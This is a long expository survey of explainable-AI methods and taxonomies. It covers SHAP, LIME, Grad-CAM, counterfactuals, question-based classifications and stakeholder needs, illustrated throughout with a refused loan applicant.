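SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, scores the inputs for one output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The players here are the inputs, and the result is the gap between the model's output for this case and a base value, the output to expect when no input is known. If F is the set of all inputs, the score of input i is

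φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The last bracket is the change in output when input i is added to S. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

Only two orders are possible for the applicant in the table, so each has a weight of ½. Late payments lower the probability from 0.60 to 0.40 when they come first and from 0.50 to 0.20 when they come second. Income lowers it from 0.60 to 0.50 when it comes first and from 0.40 to 0.20 when it comes second.

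Late payments: ½ × (0.40 − 0.60) + ½ × (0.20 − 0.50) = −0.25

Income: ½ × (0.50 − 0.60) + ½ × (0.20 − 0.40) = −0.15

The scores sum to −0.40, the change from 0.60 to 0.20. Separately, the two inputs would have lowered her result by 0.20 and 0.10. The remaining 0.10 arises only when both are worse than average, and the formula splits it equally between them.

Lundberg and Lee call the matching sum local accuracy. They also require that a missing input scores zero and that an input's score never falls if the model changes so that the input contributes the same or more, which they call consistency. Using earlier results from game theory, they prove that among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME belongs to this class of methods, which explains why its scores can be so close to Shapley values. With infinite weight on the first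 and last rows of the table, LIME's own regression returns −0.25 and −0.15. Lundberg and Lee's version of this regression, Kernel SHAP, works on any model.

The theorem does not define what it means for an input to be unknown. Lundberg and Lee define f(S) as the model's expected output given the inputs in S. To estimate it, users commonly assume that the inputs are independent and fill in the missing ones from other people's data. The table simplifies further by using average values. If low income and late payments usually occur together, both methods evaluate the model on combinations that few real applicants have. The amount of computation is also a problem, since the number of subsets doubles with each added input. Two inputs require four evaluations and twenty require more than a million, so Kernel SHAP uses a sample of the subsets.

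### Model-agnostic and model-specific methods

LIME and Kernel SHAP are model-agnostic because they need only a model's inputs and outputs. *Explainable AI in healthcare* (Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that predicts which emergency patients will get worse. The hospital could use the same procedure to explain a random forest and a neural network. This also lets an organisation that is still choosing between models compare their explanations directly.

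Grad-CAM is a model-specific method that explains convolutional networks. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a set of coarse maps, each showing where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes how strongly each map affects the score for a chosen class, adds the maps together weighted by those effects, and lays the result over the image as a heat map. A radiologist can then see whether the network responded to the lung or to a label in the corner of the X-ray. Grad-CAM requires white-box access, so an outsider who can only send queries cannot use it.

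Mumuni and Mumuni note that model-specific methods can use details of the model to produce better-tailored explanations, but that some of them interfere with the model and make its predictions worse. Knowing the model's structure can also save a lot of time. SHAP has a version for tree ensembles that computes exact Shapley values, and *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) reports that it added less than 50 milliseconds per transaction in a fraud detection system. For linear models, Lundberg and Lee's version needs only the one-line calculation that gave −1.2 points for late payments in the loan formula. The labels "model-agnostic" and "model-specific" therefore apply to individual versions of SHAP rather than to SHAP as a whole.

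Barredo Arrieta and colleagues organise their review of methods around this distinction, covering model-agnostic methods first, then those for tree ensembles and support vector machines, and then those for neural networks. Simplification is common in the first two groups. Each added layer makes a neural network harder to simplify, and they found very few attempts to simplify networks with more than one hidden layer. Feature relevance methods have become more popular for neural networks. One example is layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes shares of the output back through the layers to the inputs.

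### LIME's two places and the taxonomy for deep learning

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues correctly classify LIME as both simplification and local explanation, because it fits a simpler model that holds only near one case. LIME could also be called feature relevance under their survey's definition, because it outputs a list of scores for the inputs. One method can match all three categories because "simplification" describes how a method works, "local" describes how much of the model it covers, and "feature relevance" describes what it returns.

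The survey also has a second taxonomy, with three categories, which covers only deep learning and extends one by Gilpin and colleagues. Explanations of processing show why a particular input leads to a particular output. They include saliency maps and LIME, which is classed as a "linear proxy model". Explanations of representation describe what information the network contains. In one such method, network dissection, researchers run many images through a network and check whether individual units respond to recognisable concepts. The third category is for networks designed to be easier to interpret, for instance with an attention mechanism that records which parts of a patient's history influenced a prediction.

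The two taxonomies sort some methods differently. The first separates saliency methods for convolutional networks from those for recurrent networks, while the second groups them because they are used to answer the same question. Some simplification methods that share a category in the first fall into two in the second, because they deal with both processing and representation. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues compare the difference between processing and representation to debugging ordinary software, where a programmer may need either a trace of what the program did or a look at the data it holds. The second taxonomy is more practical for someone with a faulty network, because it starts from what that person needs to find out. However, its third category is not post-hoc, so the taxonomy cuts across the survey's own first division.

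### Where counterfactual explanations belong

A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, an applicant learns that the lender refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that she would have received it with an income of £45,000.

To find such a statement, they reverse the usual training procedure. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights. Their search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input, looking for a new case x′ that minimises

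λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the output the person wants and d is the distance from her actual case x. They raise λ until the output is close enough to y′. They measure distance by adding up the changes in all the inputs, after dividing each change by how much that input typically varies among people. This measure favours solutions that change only a few inputs.

Suppose the typical variation at the bank with the loan formula is 10 thousand in income, one late payment and three years in the job, and count each of these as one unit of change. The refused applicant needs 1.1 more points. She could get them by removing both late payments (2 units), raising her income to 57.5 thousand (2.75 units) or spending 11 more years in the job (about 3.7 units). The nearest approval, at 1.75 units, requires one fewer late payment and an income of 37.5 thousand. She cannot undo a late payment,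 so this may not help her much. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several different counterfactuals and considering which inputs they can change.

The results of their experiment depended heavily on the measure of distance. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then searched for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search returned fractional and negative values for race. When they restricted race to its two actual values, the search returned earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With their preferred measure, the results were sensible, and for both black students in the sample they included a change of race to white, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged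 does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to change the result.

The paper's title refers to the person who receives the explanation. This person learns nothing about the model's internals, but the search the paper describes uses the model's gradients, so whoever runs it needs access to them.

Wachter and colleagues argued that counterfactuals fell outside all earlier taxonomies because they describe how a decision depends on external facts, whereas other explanations tried to convey an algorithm's internal logic. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues nonetheless mention them in a single sentence under feature relevance. Recent authors have mostly separated them from feature relevance again. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists them as a type alongside feature importance, rules, examples and concepts, and *Extended Empirical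 Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* treats them as a separate family. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) correctly calls them mainly local in scope.

Counterfactual explanation is best treated as a seventh kind. The black-box lender shows how it differs from feature relevance. The applicant's SHAP score for late payments is −0.25, which might suggest that an average payment record would raise her probability from 0.20 to 0.45. The table shows that it would raise it to 0.50, enough for approval if the lender's threshold is 0.5. SHAP divides the gap fairly among the inputs, but it does not predict the effect of changing one of them. A counterfactual does, and it assigns no scores. It is not quite an explanation by example either, because the case it presents is usually invented. It also requires the output that the person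 would have preferred, which none of the six kinds needs.

### Which methods people use in 2025 and 2026

SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM are the most common methods in the recent literature. Of the 15 language-processing experts interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), eight had used SHAP, seven LIME and six gradient-based methods. *XAI-Arena* (2026) lists SHAP, LIME, counterfactuals, partial dependence plots and shuffling-based importance as common in practice.

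Medical reviews from 2026 give larger counts. Aravindkumar and colleagues cover imaging, diagnosis and rehabilitation. Four others are narrower: *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, and *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, which deals with photographs. Some studies used several methods. A dash means the review gives no count for that method.

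| Review | Studies with explanations | SHAP | LIME | Grad-CAM and variants | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aravindkumar and colleagues | 36 | 21 | about 11 | about 12 | – |
| *3D Medical Imaging* | 32 | 2 | – | 21 | layer-wise relevance propagation 5 |
| *Healthy Lifestyle Data* | 22 | 21 | 1 | – | – |
| *Palliative Care* | 61 | 9 | 1 | – | importance rankings 45, counterfactuals 3 |
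| *Oral cancer* | 47 | 3 | 1 | 31 | case-based reasoning 2 |

The type of data largely determines the choice of explanation method. Researchers with tables of patient data use SHAP or a simpler ranking, and those with images use Grad-CAM. Feature relevance is far ahead in these counts and LIME is almost the only surrogate, although Barredo Arrieta and colleagues expected simplification to keep a central role. Explanation by example is rare. Text explanations may be becoming more common, since *Artificial intelligence, explainable deep learning, and generative models for osteoporosis* finds that reports written by language models are beginning to appear as explanations for clinicians. All these counts come from medicine, and the pattern may differ in banks or courts.

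Moshkovitz and colleagues looked beyond medicine and found a gap between practice and research. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 24 used feature relevance methods, and together the respondents named 16 techniques. But of 617 papers from leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, which the team classified with a language model, only 18% dealt with feature relevance or saliency maps. Nearly a third were about concept-based explanations, which describe what a network has learned in terms of ideas people recognise, and 19% were about mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations. Both are closer to the survey's deep-learning taxonomy than to its six kinds of post-hoc explanation. Asked why they had chosen their method, 18 of the 34 respondents cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 16 popularity, and 10 the rigorous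 research behind it.

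## Classifying by question: what, who, when, why, where and how

Some researchers start with the reader and classify explanations by the situation each one serves. They ask who needs the explanation, what it should cover, when it should arrive, and so on. A bank that picks SHAP because it is easy to install, by contrast, has chosen a method before deciding who will read the result. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, gave a reason to start with the reader. Lawyers, regulators, machine learning specialists and philosophers all agree that explainable AI is important, but very few of them find out what it means to the others.

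There is also a philosophical reason to classify by question. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, describe Peter Achinstein's theory that explanation is a form of communication. It aims to give recipients the knowledge they request, so it can leave out a great deal. Their example is a neural network that rates how similar two pictures are. Most people cannot understand how it arrives at a score, but a user who sees both pictures can judge the similarity herself, which this theory counts as a sufficient explanation. Someone who classifies by the model would object that the pictures reveal nothing about the network. *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021) also draws on Achinstein, and calls data or a process explainable when the information in it can adequately answer a set of basic questions.

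### Six questions about visualising deep learning

In *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018) used all six questions to organise a survey of charts, pictures and interactive tools for understanding neural networks. They chose the questions because people use them to learn about new topics in everyday life. Each question has its own list of categories.

| Question | Categories |
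|---|---|
| Why | To interpret and explain models; to debug and improve them; to compare and select them; to teach deep learning |
| Who | Model developers and builders; model users; non-experts |
| What | The network's architecture and flow of data; its learned parameters; individual units; neurons in high-dimensional space; aggregated information |
| How | Diagrams of nodes and links; scatter plots; line charts of measures over time; analysis of particular cases; interactive experiments; algorithms that highlight parts of an input or generate typical images |
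| When | During training; after training |
| Where | Fields of application and types of model; the research community |

"Neurons in high-dimensional space" means treating a layer's values as a single point, with one dimension for each neuron. A technique such as t-SNE then reduces these dimensions to two, so a researcher can plot each case as a dot. "Aggregated information" covers groups of cases and summary measures such as accuracy.

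Answering the six questions describes a piece of research. In Hohman and colleagues' invented example, model developers (who) are working on a problem in urban planning (where). After training a convolutional network (when), they plot its neurons' activations (what) using t-SNE (how) to interpret what the network has learned (why). A table in the survey marks which categories each of 38 real works belongs to under the same questions. A developer can use the table to find tools for a particular purpose, such as comparing models during training. The categories overlap, and a developer may well learn something from a tool designed for non-experts.

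Asking "what" separately from "how" prevents some mistakes. One of the surveyed projects used a neural network to estimate population from satellite images. The researchers laid a heat map over the images to show where the network's estimates were most wrong. These places included an army base, a national laboratory and Walt Disney World, which all show signs of human activity but have no registered residents. The heat map looks much like the output of Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions that most influenced a network, so anyone who knew only that the technique was a heat map might have misread it that way.

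The scheme has gaps as a classification of explainable AI in general. It covers only neural networks, so it leaves out white-box models such as the loan formula. Saliency maps and most other post-hoc methods for image networks share one of the six categories under "how", and Hohman and colleagues deliberately leave their details to other surveys. "Where" covers two unrelated things, the fields in which people use visualisation and the conferences and websites where researchers publish. The list of publication venues helps newcomers to the literature but not people who need an explanation.

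Viganò and Magazzeni's *Explainable Security* (2018) also uses all six questions. It is a research plan for explaining the security of computer systems, inspired by DARPA's programme, rather than a survey of explainable AI. "Where" means the place where people can find the explanation, such as a privacy policy (which users typically scroll past), a separate web page, or a service that answers queries. Viganò and Magazzeni prefer to attach the explanation to the system itself, possibly with a digital signature. Their "who" includes attackers, because a security tool may have to explain to an attacker how to carry out the attack it has found. Rosenfeld and Richardson draw on this to warn that an explanation written for a system's designer can be very dangerous in an attacker's hands.

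### Schemes with fewer questions

Rosenfeld and Richardson ask why, who, what, when and how about systems in which people work with software agents. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues organize the opening discussion of their survey under what, why, what for and how. They have no separate "who" because their definition of explainability already includes the audience. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) uses only what, how and why. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) uses who, what and how as steps for designing an explanation.

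| Scheme | What | Who | When | Why | Where | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hohman and colleagues | Parts of a network | Three groups, by expertise | During or after training | Four purposes | Field of use; place of publication | Visual technique |
| Viganò and Magazzeni | System, threats, attacks and defences | Everyone involved, including attackers | Whole life of the system | Security and trust | Where people find the explanation | Language and format |
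| Rosenfeld and Richardson | Way of producing the explanation | Regular users, experts, outside bodies | Before, during or after the task | How necessary it is | – | Evaluation |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Definition of explainability | Part of the definition | – | Barriers to using AI, and the search for knowledge; "what for" adds nine goals | – | White-box model or post-hoc method |
| Palacio and colleagues | Inputs and outputs of the method | – | – | Causal or non-causal meaning | – | Procedure of the method |
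| Dhar and colleagues | Content of the explanation | Four groups, by knowledge and goal | – | Included in "who" | – | Format of delivery |

The same word often has a different meaning from one row to the next. Rosenfeld and Richardson, for example, use "why" for how much a system needs explanations, which they rate as not helpful, beneficial or critical. They judge this by the system's task, so an explanation that the law requires but the task does not can count as merely beneficial. By that standard, the refused applicant's explanation is not critical, because the bank's model would work equally well if she never received one.

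Palacio and colleagues ask about the explanation method but not about its reader. They define an explanation as a process that describes facts in a way that helps people understand them, and an interpretation as the meaning someone assigns to the result. Their questions distinguish LIME from SHAP in a way that the labels "local" and "feature relevance" do not. Both methods take a model's input and output (what), query the model on altered inputs and fit a linear model (how), and return its coefficients. LIME's coefficients represent an input's influence close to the case, while SHAP's approximate its average contribution to the output. Neither meaning is causal. Because the coefficients differ in meaning, −0.27 and −0.25 can both be correct scores for the late payments of the black-box lender's applicant. But the lender cannot use these three questions to determine which number would help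 her.

### The changing meaning of "how"

Hohman and colleagues use "how" for a visual technique, such as a scatter plot. Palacio and colleagues use it similarly, for the steps by which a method produces its output. Dhar and colleagues use it for delivery. Once the method is chosen, the designer decides whether to present the result as numbers, a picture, text or an interactive tool.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues answer "how" with the division between white-box models and post-hoc explanation, so their whole classification by model, with its three levels of transparency and six kinds of post-hoc method, is the answer to one question in a question-based scheme. Rosenfeld and Richardson put this division under "what". Their six answers to that question begin with explanations taken directly from a white-box model and include four kinds of post-hoc tool. A person can therefore use the two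 classifications together, by asking all six questions and answering one of them with the model-based classification.

Researchers have concentrated on the "what" question. Rosenfeld and Richardson sorted the papers they had read according to the question each one mainly addressed. Their table has 70 entries under "what" and only 18 under "why", "who", "when" and "how" together. They argue that the neglected questions matter because the answers strongly affect which explanation a system should produce.

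Their own "how" stands for evaluation. They want to grade three things: the model's performance, the explanation it comes with, and the user's understanding. To combine the grades, they propose a formula:

Utility = Π (Impₙ × Gradeₙ), where Σ Impₙ = 1

Each goal n has a grade between 0 and 1 and an importance weight, Impₙ, and the formula multiplies all the grades and weights together. If a system must be fair and is not, its fairness grade is zero, which makes its total zero, as intended for a strict requirement.

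The weights, however, have no effect on which system ranks higher. Suppose system A scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for transparency, and system B scores 0.7 for both. With weights of 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for transparency, A's overall score is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.072 and B's is 0.078. Swapping the weights changes neither result, because the order of multiplication makes no difference. Using the weights as exponents would fix this. A would then score 0.80 to B's 0.70 when accuracy has the larger weight, and 0.56 to B's 0.70 when transparency does. Assigning the individual scores is a harder problem, and Rosenfeld and Richardson admit that there is no accepted scale for how understandable or faithful an explanation is.

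### Before deployment, with the decision, or after an incident

Authors also use "when" differently. Hohman and colleagues distinguish between during and after training, which suits developers, but a system affects loan applicants only after training. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, use timings that suit people outside the development team. An explanation may come before deployment, for someone who must approve the system; at the same time as a decision, for a doctor who must decide whether to act on the model's output; or after an incident, for an accident investigator.

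McDermid and colleagues illustrate the value of an early explanation with two neural networks that predict whether a patient in intensive care is ready to come off a ventilator. A convolutional network was right in 86.5% of cases and another deep network in 87.1%, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer either. They applied DeepLIFT, a feature relevance method for neural networks, to compare them. Ethnicity, gender and age had importance close to zero in the convolutional network, whereas age and gender mattered more in the other. The convolutional network also relied more on measurements that a clinician would normally consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. A regulator would want to know this before approving either network. The low importance of ethnicity, gender and age does not prove that the convolutional network is less biased, since, as McDermid and colleagues point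 out, preventing a model from using such characteristics rarely removes the risk of bias.

Rosenfeld and Richardson think timing limits the choice of method. They say that if someone has to check a system's fairness before it acts, white-box models and some kinds of feature analysis can work, but most post-hoc tools will work poorly because they are only loosely connected to the model's logic. This doubt about faithfulness would apply just as much after the decision. A bank or hospital can also run a post-hoc method on test cases before deployment, as the ventilator example shows.

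### One refused loan, two explanations

The applicant rejected under the bank's formula had an income of 30 thousand, two late payments and three years in her job. McDermid and colleagues place mortgage applicants among the people who are affected by a model's output but do not use the model, and financial regulators in another group. The table lists answers to the six questions for both, using "where" as Viganò and Magazzeni do and "how" to mean the method together with its format.

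| Question | The refused applicant | A regulator approving the system |
|---|---|---|
| Who | A person affected by the decision, with no technical training | An outside body that protects applicants |
| Why | To challenge the refusal or get approval next time | To be confident that the system complies with the law |
| When | With the decision | Before deployment |
| What | Her record and her score | The whole formula and the data behind it |
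| Where | In the refusal letter | In the bank's application for approval |
| How | Points lost on each input and changes that would bring approval, in plain words | Every coefficient, with tests on different groups of applicants |

The bank could tell the applicant in its letter how many points she lost for late payments and how far her score fell short. She could then decide whether to challenge the refusal. If the bank had recorded one of her two late payments by mistake, correcting it would not change the decision, but if both were mistakes, the bank would have to approve the loan. She could not work this out from a letter that gave only "late payments" as the reason.

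The regulator needs to examine how much the formula rewards time in a job, which the letter need not mention. The formula gives 0.1 points for each year. An applicant with the same income and late payments, but 20 years in the job, would score 0.6 and get the loan. The extra 17 years are worth as much as 42.5 thousand in income. A regulator who saw the coefficients could ask whether this puts young people at a disadvantage, and whether the bank's past loans justify it. The approval process does not include an explanation for our applicant, because it takes place before deployment, when the bank has not refused anyone. McDermid and colleagues therefore mark explanations of single outputs as not applicable at this stage.

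The regulator's needs change if the applicant complains and her refusal is investigated as an incident. McDermid and colleagues call for investigators to have explanations of both the particular output and the whole model, since they may want to know whether one person's bad result is part of a pattern. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) reports a similar finding from interviews with various stakeholders, who wanted both kinds of explanation and sometimes wanted the general ones to refer to particular cases.

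Suppose the bank uses its 500 trees instead of the formula. It can still serve the applicant fairly well by running the trees on altered versions of her application until one is approved. The regulator is worse off, because a surrogate tree would be wrong about some applicants, possibly the ones the regulator is worried about. The applicant's answers are therefore compatible with either type of model, while the regulator's favour a white-box one.

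Rosenfeld and Richardson similarly say that only transparency may be enough when the motive is legal. But they also say that feature analysis will probably satisfy an outside legal body checking that a model does not misuse certain inputs. These statements are consistent only if "legal" covers more than one purpose. A regulator checking for a single forbidden input needs less explanation than one approving the whole system. Few practitioners seem to have either purpose in mind. Of the 34 people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, only three (8.8%) gave regulatory compliance as a goal of their explanations, whereas more than half wanted to build trust or debug a model.

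### Whether the answers select a method

One objection to this classification is that the questions describe needs without determining which method to use. McDermid and colleagues largely concede this. They match groups of people to candidate methods but say that the matches are not unique solutions. For example, either LIME or DeepLIFT could provide the local explanation for an accident involving a deep neural network. Dhar and colleagues likewise describe their matches as starting points, not firm recommendations.

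The two sets of matches also differ for the refused applicant. For people in her position, McDermid and colleagues suggest Kernel SHAP, DeepLIFT or an interpretable model. Dhar and colleagues consider counterfactual explanations the best fit, and assign SHAP and LIME to developers and auditors. Both expect that she may want to contest the decision, so different assumptions about her purpose do not fully explain the disagreement. Rosenfeld and Richardson's list of open problems includes finding tasks for which one type of explanation is clearly better.

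Dhar and colleagues use the questions to choose a method for a hypothetical hospital model that predicts whether patients with chronic heart failure will return within 30 days. The explanation is for a clinician who must decide quickly whether to intervene and wants to know which factors are behind one patient's result. The hospital has full access to the model but little money for computing. Based on these answers, Dhar and colleagues choose SHAP, presented as a ranked bar chart.

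The example shows that the questions can lead to a decision, but not that they lead to only one. According to their own table, counterfactuals serve clinicians better, and counterfactuals would also seem more helpful to someone choosing a treatment. They chose a different method because they had decided to explain which factors drove the prediction. They also acknowledge that designing for the clinician may leave the patient without an explanation.

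The questions are easier to defend as a way of ruling methods out. Dhar and colleagues include access to the model and the computation required under "what". Lack of white-box access rules out every method that needs gradients, and Kernel SHAP may need hundreds of queries for one explanation, which is too slow for some systems that must respond immediately. The model-based classification does not select a method either. Under it, the bank's 500 trees need a post-hoc explanation, but there are six kinds to choose from.

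*Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) answers the objection more directly by matching methods to the questions users ask. Feature relevance answers "Why?", and a counterfactual answers "How to be that?", or what would have to change to get a different output. This partly settles the disagreement about the applicant, who might well ask both questions and so need both kinds of explanation.

The matching works only if the designer has identified the user's question correctly. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) tested the list of user questions behind this approach on 12 sessions in which art historians thought aloud while using software. Some of the questions were hard to tell apart, and the researchers had to add 11 new ones. Even when the designer identifies the question correctly, some choices remain. For example, which counterfactual the applicant receives depends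 on how the bank measures distance.

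## The people who need explanations and what they ask

Anyone designing an explanation around its readers has to know who they are and what they would ask. Researchers have drawn up several lists of both. Most relied on other papers or their own experience, and the few who questioned people directly found some demands that the lists had missed.

### Nine goals and their audiences

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues distinguish five audiences: domain experts who use a model, such as doctors; people affected by its decisions; developers, data scientists and product owners; managers and executives; and regulators. They also collected the reasons that papers gave for making models explainable, grouped them into nine goals, and matched each goal to its main audiences. The last column below shows the number of papers they cite for each goal. A paper may have several goals.

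| Goal | What the explanation should help people do | Main audiences | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | Relate the model's output to the decision they face | All | 111 |
| Transferability | See the model's limits and reuse it elsewhere | Domain experts, data scientists | 50 |
| Accessibility | Take part in improving the model without technical training | Product owners, managers, affected people | 31 |
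| Confidence | Judge whether the model is stable and reliable | Domain experts, developers, managers, regulators | 15 |
| Fairness | Detect bias | Affected people, regulators | 14 |
| Trustworthiness | Judge whether the model will act as intended | Domain experts, affected people | 9 |
| Interactivity | Query and adjust the model | Domain experts, affected people | 8 |
| Causality | Find possible causes to test | Domain experts, managers, regulators | 7 |
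| Privacy awareness | Find out what the model has stored about people | Affected people, regulators | 1 |

Informativeness is the most common goal in the surveyed papers, partly because almost any explanation gives somebody some information. Nearly all the papers that extract rules from a black box give it as their reason. Several authors call trust the primary aim of explainable AI, yet only nine of the surveyed papers pursue it. Fairness, which may matter most to the refused loan applicant, has about an eighth as many papers as informativeness.

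An explanation can help or harm privacy. It may show a model's owner that the model has memorised personal details, but it could also leak those details to an outsider.

### Five classes of stakeholder

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, adapted these audiences into five classes of stakeholder. They searched the literature for what each class wants from AI systems and found 29 wishes in more than 100 publications. They discuss two wishes for each class, shown here with an example from the bank.

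| Class | At the bank | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The loan officer who works with the model's scores | A usable system, and neither too much nor too little trust in it |
| Developers | The statisticians who build the model | To check that it works as intended, and to improve its performance |
| Affected parties | The applicant | Fair and ethical treatment |
| Deployers | The manager who decides to introduce the model | Acceptance by staff, and compliance with the law |
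| Regulators | The financial regulator | Trustworthy systems, and someone to hold accountable for mistakes |

Separating users from affected parties is useful because a loan officer works with the model every day, while the applicant may never learn that it exists. In both surveys, fairness matters most to affected people and regulators. Langer and colleagues assign trustworthiness to regulators, while Barredo Arrieta and colleagues assign it to domain experts and affected people. The surveys also differ on privacy, which Langer and colleagues assign to users.

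Both surveys report what other researchers say people want, so neither can settle these disagreements. Langer and colleagues admit that most of their sources only claim that explanations would satisfy a wish. Of the 34 sources they list for fairness, 31 contain no empirical work on the question. When a paper did not say who held a wish, Langer and colleagues mostly used common sense to decide whose it was.

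Their most useful distinction is between having a wish fulfilled and knowing whether it has been fulfilled. An explanation may show the applicant that the bank's formula disadvantages young people. This doesn't make the formula fairer, but it gives her grounds for a complaint. They add that some wishes may not be justified. For example, someone who fails a personnel test may want to know why, but a full answer could help later candidates game the test.

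### How Liao and colleagues built the XAI Question Bank

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) expressed people's needs for explanations as questions they might ask about a system. Their XAI Question Bank combines questions that existing techniques can answer with questions that came up in interviews.

They started from the taxonomy by Guidotti and colleagues, listed the kinds of explanation that post-hoc methods produce, and worked out which question each one answers. Four types of question came from earlier research on devices that adapt to their surroundings: how, why, why not and what if. Two more came from the techniques. "How to be that" asks what change would produce a different output, and "how to still be this" asks which changes would leave the output as it is. Questions about the system's data, output and performance brought the total to nine types.

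Liao and colleagues then interviewed 20 user-experience and design practitioners at IBM for 45 to 60 minutes each. Most picked an AI product they had worked on, listed the questions its users asked, and went through cards showing the bank's types of question. Those who had time ranked the cards by priority. The interviews produced 170 user questions, and the bank's nine types covered 124 of them. Another 22 made sense only for a particular product, such as a request for an article summary. From the remaining 24, the researchers identified five new forms of question, including how the system will change over time and what a technical term means.

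"Why" came up for every product and often ranked near the top. Users typically asked it after an unexpected output, so they often meant "why not the output I expected?" One practitioner, who worked on a tool for managing sales stock, was dissatisfied with LIME for this reason. LIME could identify a boot cut as the reason a garment would not sell, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have sold better.

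To the researchers' surprise, questions about performance repeatedly ranked last. The practitioners doubted that an accuracy figure or a confidence score would help users decide what to do. "What if", "how to be that" and "how to still be this" did not rank high either, and only three of the users' questions were of these types.

The interviews also showed why people want explanations. A supply-chain manager who learns that a delivery will be late needs to know the cause, because the manager can't do anything about the weather but may be able to fix a smaller problem with a phone call. Other users wanted to know when the system fails, how to give it better input, or how to correct it. However, these reports are second-hand, since they came from practitioners speaking on behalf of their users, and the practitioners all worked for one company.

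### From question to technique

*Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* gives a later version of the mapping from questions to techniques. The middle column below puts each type of question in a loan applicant's words.

| Type | An applicant might ask | Suggested techniques |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the bank score people? | Surrogate tree, feature relevance for the whole model, partial dependence plot |
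| Why | Why did you refuse me? | LIME, SHAP, a rule that guarantees the output, similar cases with the same outcome |
| Why not | Why didn't you approve me, when you approved my neighbour? | Counterfactual, typical cases with the other outcome |
| How to be that | What would get me approved? | Counterfactual |
| How to still be this | How far could my income fall before you turned me down? | A rule or range of values that guarantees the output |
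| What if | What if I apply again in a year? | Partial dependence or individual conditional expectation plot |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong? | Accuracy measures, uncertainty of each output |
| Data | Whose loans did it learn from? | Documentation of the training data |
| Output | What is the score for? | Documentation of the system |

The questions "why not" and "how to be that" are easy to confuse, and a counterfactual may answer either. A person asks "why not" when a result surprises her and she wants it compared with the one she expected. If she wants to change the result, she asks "how to be that", and the answer should contain only changes she can make.

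With a white-box model, the bank can answer the first six questions without any of these techniques. If the refused applicant waits a year and nothing else changes, her score rises from −1.1 to −1.0 and her probability of approval from 0.25 to about 0.27. If she had no late payments, her score would be 0.5, and her income could fall by 12.5 thousand before the bank refused her. The bank cannot answer the last three questions from the formula, which does not show how often it is wrong or whose loans were used to fit it. The bank has to document those facts whichever kind of model it chooses.

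The mapping is a starting point for designers, and it reflects what was easy to obtain, since it includes only methods from open-source toolkits.

### Whether research answers the questions

Shen and Huang (2021), in *Explaining the Road Not Taken*, compared the bank with research on explaining language-processing systems. They collected 218 papers from 2015 to 2020 and sorted the explanations into 12 forms, such as highlighted words, rules and free text. They counted each paper once, splitting the count equally if it used several forms. They then matched each form to those of the bank's 43 questions that it had answered in the literature.

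Feature relevance made up 44% of the total. Forms that can answer "why is this instance given this prediction?" made up about 75%, while the form that can answer "why P instead of Q?" made up less than 1%. Only three papers dealt with counterfactual explanations. Of the 43 questions, 16 concern what a system does not do, so Shen and Huang conclude that users want this information but research rarely provides it.

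The gap for "why P instead of Q?" is convincing because the IBM practitioners described the same problem. The figure of 16 is weaker evidence. Six of those questions are about other matters, such as the limitations of the data. Another seven are "what if", "how to be that" or "how to still be this" questions, and the practitioners mentioned only three such questions from users. The number of questions in the bank measures how many ways there are to ask something, which is a poor guide to how often people ask it.

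Answering "why not" is also harder than it looks, because the question may leave the alternative unstated. In an example Shen and Huang take from other researchers, someone asks why a system chose to hire a particular person. The questioner may mean "rather than nobody" or "rather than another candidate", and these need different answers.

In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. They chose people with varying knowledge of birds and of AI. The participants answered a survey based on the bank and then looked at four styles of explanation for three real identifications, two of which were wrong.

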